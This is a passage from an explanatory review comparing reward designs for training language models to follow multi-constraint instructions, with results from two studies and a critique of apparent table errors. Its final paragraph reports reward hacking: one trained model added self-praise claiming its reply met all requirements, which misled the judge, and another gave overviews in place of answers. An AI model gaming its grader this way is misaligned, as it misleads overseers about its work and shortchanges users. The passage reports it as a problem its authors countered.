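Developers can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If a reply meets *m* of *k* constraints, two obvious scores, or rewards, are

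$$R_{\text{share}} = \frac{m}{k} \qquad R_{\text{all}} = \mathbf{1}[m=k]$$

The two rewards, averaged over replies, are the constraint satisfaction rate and the full success rate, so the choice of reward determines which one training optimizes.

Rewarding a model for the share of constraints it meets lets it learn even when it never gets a reply fully right, because meeting six constraints out of ten scores higher than meeting five. But incomplete replies can also score highly. A model that always drops the hardest of five constraints averages 0.8, the same as a model that gets four replies in five fully right and misses every constraint in the fifth. The user would much prefer the second model, which scores higher only if the reward is all-or-nothing, with no credit for a reply that misses any constraint.

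An all-or-nothing reward is difficult to train with because the model may hardly ever earn it. If training samples eight replies to each request and each has a 10% chance of meeting every constraint, all eight fail 43% of the time, rising to 92% if the chance is 1%. When every reply scores 0, the scores don't distinguish better replies from worse ones.

He and colleagues used the all-or-nothing reward to train Llama 4 Maverick. Human experts wrote the training requests, and one fine-tuned copy of the model turned them into lists of criteria. Another copy, trained on human verdicts, judged the replies. On a held-out set, the judge's agreement with people rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini.

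On the *AdvancedIF* benchmark, training raised the share of replies that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%. For multi-turn conversations, the share rose from 51.0% to 56.4%. The trained model improved from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, which it hadn't trained for, and stayed at about 90% on IFEval. The conversation scores cover only the last reply, so they don't show whether training slows the decline from turn to turn.

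They also trained the model with the share of criteria met and with an equal mix of the two rewards. The published results, as percentages of replies that met every criterion, are:

| Reward | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
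| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but the last two rows probably contain mistakes. As printed, the share-based reward was 8 points better than the all-or-nothing reward in conversations but made the model 11 points worse on single requests. Every other model in the paper does better on single requests than in conversations. Swapping the two numbers in the share-based row would give 64.4 on single requests and 49.8 in conversations, which fits the rest of the table and leaves the average unchanged.

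The row for the equal mix is inconsistent too. Its three scores average 52.8, but the stated average is 55.7. The score for single requests is also 55.7, so it may be a copying error. A value of 64.3 would make the average correct.

The all-or-nothing reward comes first in every column with both corrections, but without them the share-based reward is best for conversations. Asking He and colleagues for the original scores would help anyone who wants to use this result to train a model for multi-turn use.

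They suggest that the all-or-nothing reward did best because it matches how the benchmark scores replies, and because errors on single criteria add noise to a share-based reward. The test also suited the all-or-nothing reward because Llama 4 Maverick got about half of the benchmark's replies fully right before training, so it could probably earn the reward often. The best coding agent in MTAC-IFBench gets about one turn in eight fully right and most get fewer, so the same reward would be much harder to learn from on that benchmark. A sensible approach might be to start with the share-based reward and switch to all-or-nothing once the model succeeds often enough.

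### Training with checklists

A weighted version of the share-based reward did well on single requests. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 real user requests and weighted each item by importance. They had a larger model score replies on every item from 0 to 100, and also used programs for the items that code could check. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer whichever of two replies had the higher weighted average.

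Comparing replies in pairs avoids the problem of rare rewards, because one failed reply can still be better than another. Training used only the 40% of pairs whose replies differed most on at least one item, to give the model a clearer signal.

On FollowBench, the share of constraints met rose from 82.6% to 84.4%, and the share of replies that met all of them rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. The gap between the two gains was largest for requests with five constraints, where the first rate rose by 2.0 points and the second by 7.4. The power rule predicts that an increase from 79.0% to 81.0% on each of five constraints would raise full success from 54.4% to about 61.6%, close to the measured 61.8%. The prediction is less accurate for requests with fewer constraints.

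Rewarding a model for partial success can raise its rate of full success by making it more reliable on each constraint. Viswanathan and colleagues didn't train a version with an all-or-nothing reward, so their results can't show which reward is better. They also excluded conversations of more than two turns from the training data, and FollowBench tests only single requests.

The kind of feedback also mattered. Training on the preferences of either of two general-purpose reward models, which give each reply one overall score without a checklist, lowered full success on FollowBench, to 69.5% with one and 70.4% with the other.

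In both training studies, the models produced some replies that scored well without helping the user. Llama 4 Maverick learned to add claims such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge. The Qwen model sometimes wrote a general overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, He and colleagues added criteria requiring a complete reply without such self-praise, and Viswanathan and colleagues required every reply to address the request directly. These extra criteria are especially useful with an all-or-nothing reward, because a reply that breaks one of them gets no reward even if it meets all the user's constraints.
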